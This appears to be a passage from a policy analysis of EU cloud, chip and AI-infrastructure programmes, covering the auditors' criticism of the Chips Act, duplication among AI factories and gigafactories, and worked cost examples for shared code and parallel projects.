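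Others were also already working in the same field when Gaia-X began. Bauer and colleagues note that Germany's Fraunhofer research society had started a government-funded project on standards for exchanging data in 2015. That year the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise opened Cloud28+, a catalogue of independent cloud providers, originally for the European market. In 2020 the member states announced a European alliance for industrial data and cloud, and the joint cloud project followed in 2023. Its €1.2 billion averages €150 million a year, about 0.5% of what Amazon's cloud business invested in 2022.

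Berjon and colleagues wrote that none of these projects, including the EU's Digital Europe Programme and the joint cloud project, had produced "any market impact" or a marketable product. They blamed the lack of any duty to sell the results, as well as slow approval, small grants and too much attention to training. One of the pitch's contributors, Francesco Bonfiglio, had been chief executive of Gaia-X, so the criticism was at least well informed.

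It came too early to judge the joint cloud project, because the Commission had approved the aid only 13 months before and such projects need three to five years to deliver. Market shares do not show whether the programmes helped either. Schaubroeck's (2026) chart of the Synergy figures shows that most of the fall in European cloud providers' share came before 2021, when hardly any of this money had reached companies. The programmes may or may not have contributed to the later stability.

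### What the auditors found

The most reliable evidence is about chips. *The EU's strategy for microchips* (European Court of Auditors, 2025) examined a decade of EU policy. The 2013 strategy was meant to stop Europe's share of world production from shrinking. Europe's production capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster, so Europe's share fell.

The Commission then wrote the Chips Act in a hurry, without a full evaluation of why the earlier strategy had failed. The auditors warned that the Act could suffer from the same problems. The Act aims for 20% of the world market by 2030, but the Commission itself forecasts 11.7%. The Dutch machine maker ASML had estimated that reaching 20% would take about €251 billion of investment, nearly three times the €86 billion in public and private money that the Act was supposed to mobilise.

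The Commission directly controls about €4.5 billion of that sum, or 5%. Governments and companies decide on the rest. The Commission has no mandate to coordinate national spending and lacks much of the information it would need to do so. For ten chip companies, the auditors themselves found more than 400 state aid grants worth €1.6 billion, 83% of it from France and Germany. The Commission never evaluated what its first joint chip project, approved in 2018 with €1.9 billion in aid, contributed to the strategy.

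The auditors found that the Commission's partial information made gaps and overlaps harder to identify, so it could not reliably tell whether governments had paid twice for the same factory. They did not find that this had happened. Their finding is weaker than the critics' charge but arguably more worrying, since nobody can correct an unrecorded overlap.

Some of the spending does look scattered. By November 2024 the EU's chip partnership had chosen 29 advice centres for 25 participating countries and was planning a second call for the remaining four. The auditors also followed two successful research projects whose equipment is now used mainly to make chips outside Europe. That spending did little for European output, though it was not duplicated.

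The auditors had reached similar conclusions about AI in May 2024. Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission's AI policy* reports that they criticised uncoordinated measures and poor monitoring of projects, and heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* adds that they considered the investment targets outdated and vague. The Commission seems to have prepared more carefully since. Before it proposed new rules for cloud and AI, a Commission study compared three sets of measures with a baseline and estimated their costs and benefits, which the Commission had not done for the Chips Act.

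### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU now has 19 AI factories, which give researchers and young companies access to public supercomputers, and 13 smaller "antennas" that extend them to other regions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. A table in CEPS's *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (2025) lists the industries each factory is designated to serve, and several factories have health on their list.

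This is less wasteful than it sounds, because computing time used by a hospital in Finland is not available to one in Spain, and two supercomputers can do twice the work of one. Duplication is costly for things that any number of people can use at once, such as software, training courses, data formats and application forms. If nineteen sites each wrote their own software for handling medical images, they would pay for it nineteen times.

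The gigafactories are far larger. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU adopted the legal framework at the start of 2026 and that the Commission published its call for bids just before the summer break. Each site would need at least €4–5 billion, under a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Open Future describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand. This partly addresses EuroStack's complaint that the plan subsidises suppliers without securing users, although the guaranteed users would be public bodies that already have the AI factories.

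*The AI Gigafactory*, an article in the journal Internet Policy Review, objects that contracts with private co-financers would move public money and control into private hands. Whether the programmes duplicate effort depends largely on who decides how many sites Europe needs. In 2025 the Commission received 76 expressions of interest for about five gigafactories, covering 60 possible sites in 16 countries. Governments that lose the competition may well build their own.

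### Whether federation and joint buying would help

The industry initiative proposes connecting what already exists before paying for anything new. Berjon and colleagues would make new grants depend on sales. Their proposed inventory of European products would cost very little and would also give the Commission some of the information that the auditors found missing.

Federation is harder to defend as a solution, because Gaia-X and Cloud28+ were federations too. Berjon and colleagues expect industry to agree on standards faster than officials can, and would judge a standard by how many suppliers adopt it. But Gaia-X attracted several hundred members, so joining evidently takes little commitment. Orders placed through the federation would be a better measure than supplier adoption.

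A new federation can also add work. If 20 cloud companies each connect their services directly to all the others, they need 190 connections (20 × 19 ÷ 2). With one common interface, each company adapts its service once, for a total of 20 adaptations. If three programmes each publish an interface and customers ask for all of them, the total rises to 60. A EuroStack standard would therefore save effort only if it replaced or adopted earlier ones, which is a good reason to start from whatever is usable in Gaia-X.

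Open source does more to prevent double payment. France, Germany and the Netherlands each have an office package for public servants, but the Dutch government assembled much of its package from existing open-source parts. If a document editor costs €3 million to write and €500,000 to adapt to one country's rules, three governments would pay €10.5 million working separately and €4.5 million sharing the code. Governments that share code need to contribute their changes back, because a government that doesn't will soon be maintaining a separate product.

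The Commission's proposed role as a joint buyer would spare public bodies from running dozens of similar tenders. It would not stop governments from funding similar projects, because different ministries usually handle buying and subsidies. To prevent that, governments would have to report their technology grants and the results to one register, and the Commission would have to check it before approving state aid. Berjon and colleagues instead suggest an industry body to assess new EU initiatives. Its members would know the market, but they would also be judging grants to their competitors.

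### When parallel projects are worth having

Some duplication is useful, because nobody knows in advance which project will work. Suppose a good European alternative to Nvidia's programming tools would be worth €500 million to the public, one attempt costs €60 million, and each attempt has a 30% chance of success:

| Number of attempts | Chance that at least one works | Expected value added by the last attempt |
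|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | €150 million |
| 2 | 51% | €105 million |
| 3 | 66% | €74 million |
| 4 | 76% | €51 million |

Three attempts are worth funding, and a fourth would cost more than it adds. This result holds only if the attempts differ enough to fail for different reasons. Four teams that share a design or depend on the same late delivery of chips are little better than one. Someone also has to stop the attempts that fail, as NASA did with Rocketplane Kistler. Governments find this difficult when each project is in a different country and has its own minister defending it.

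Data centres need a different rule, because Europe already knows how to build them. Extra sites are worth building as long as customers use their capacity. If five gigafactories costing €4.5 billion each ran at 60% of capacity, three full ones could do the same work, and Europe would have spent €9 billion too much. The Commission could reduce that risk by approving each gigafactory only after the previous one had signed enough customers, though companies would then wait longer for computing time.
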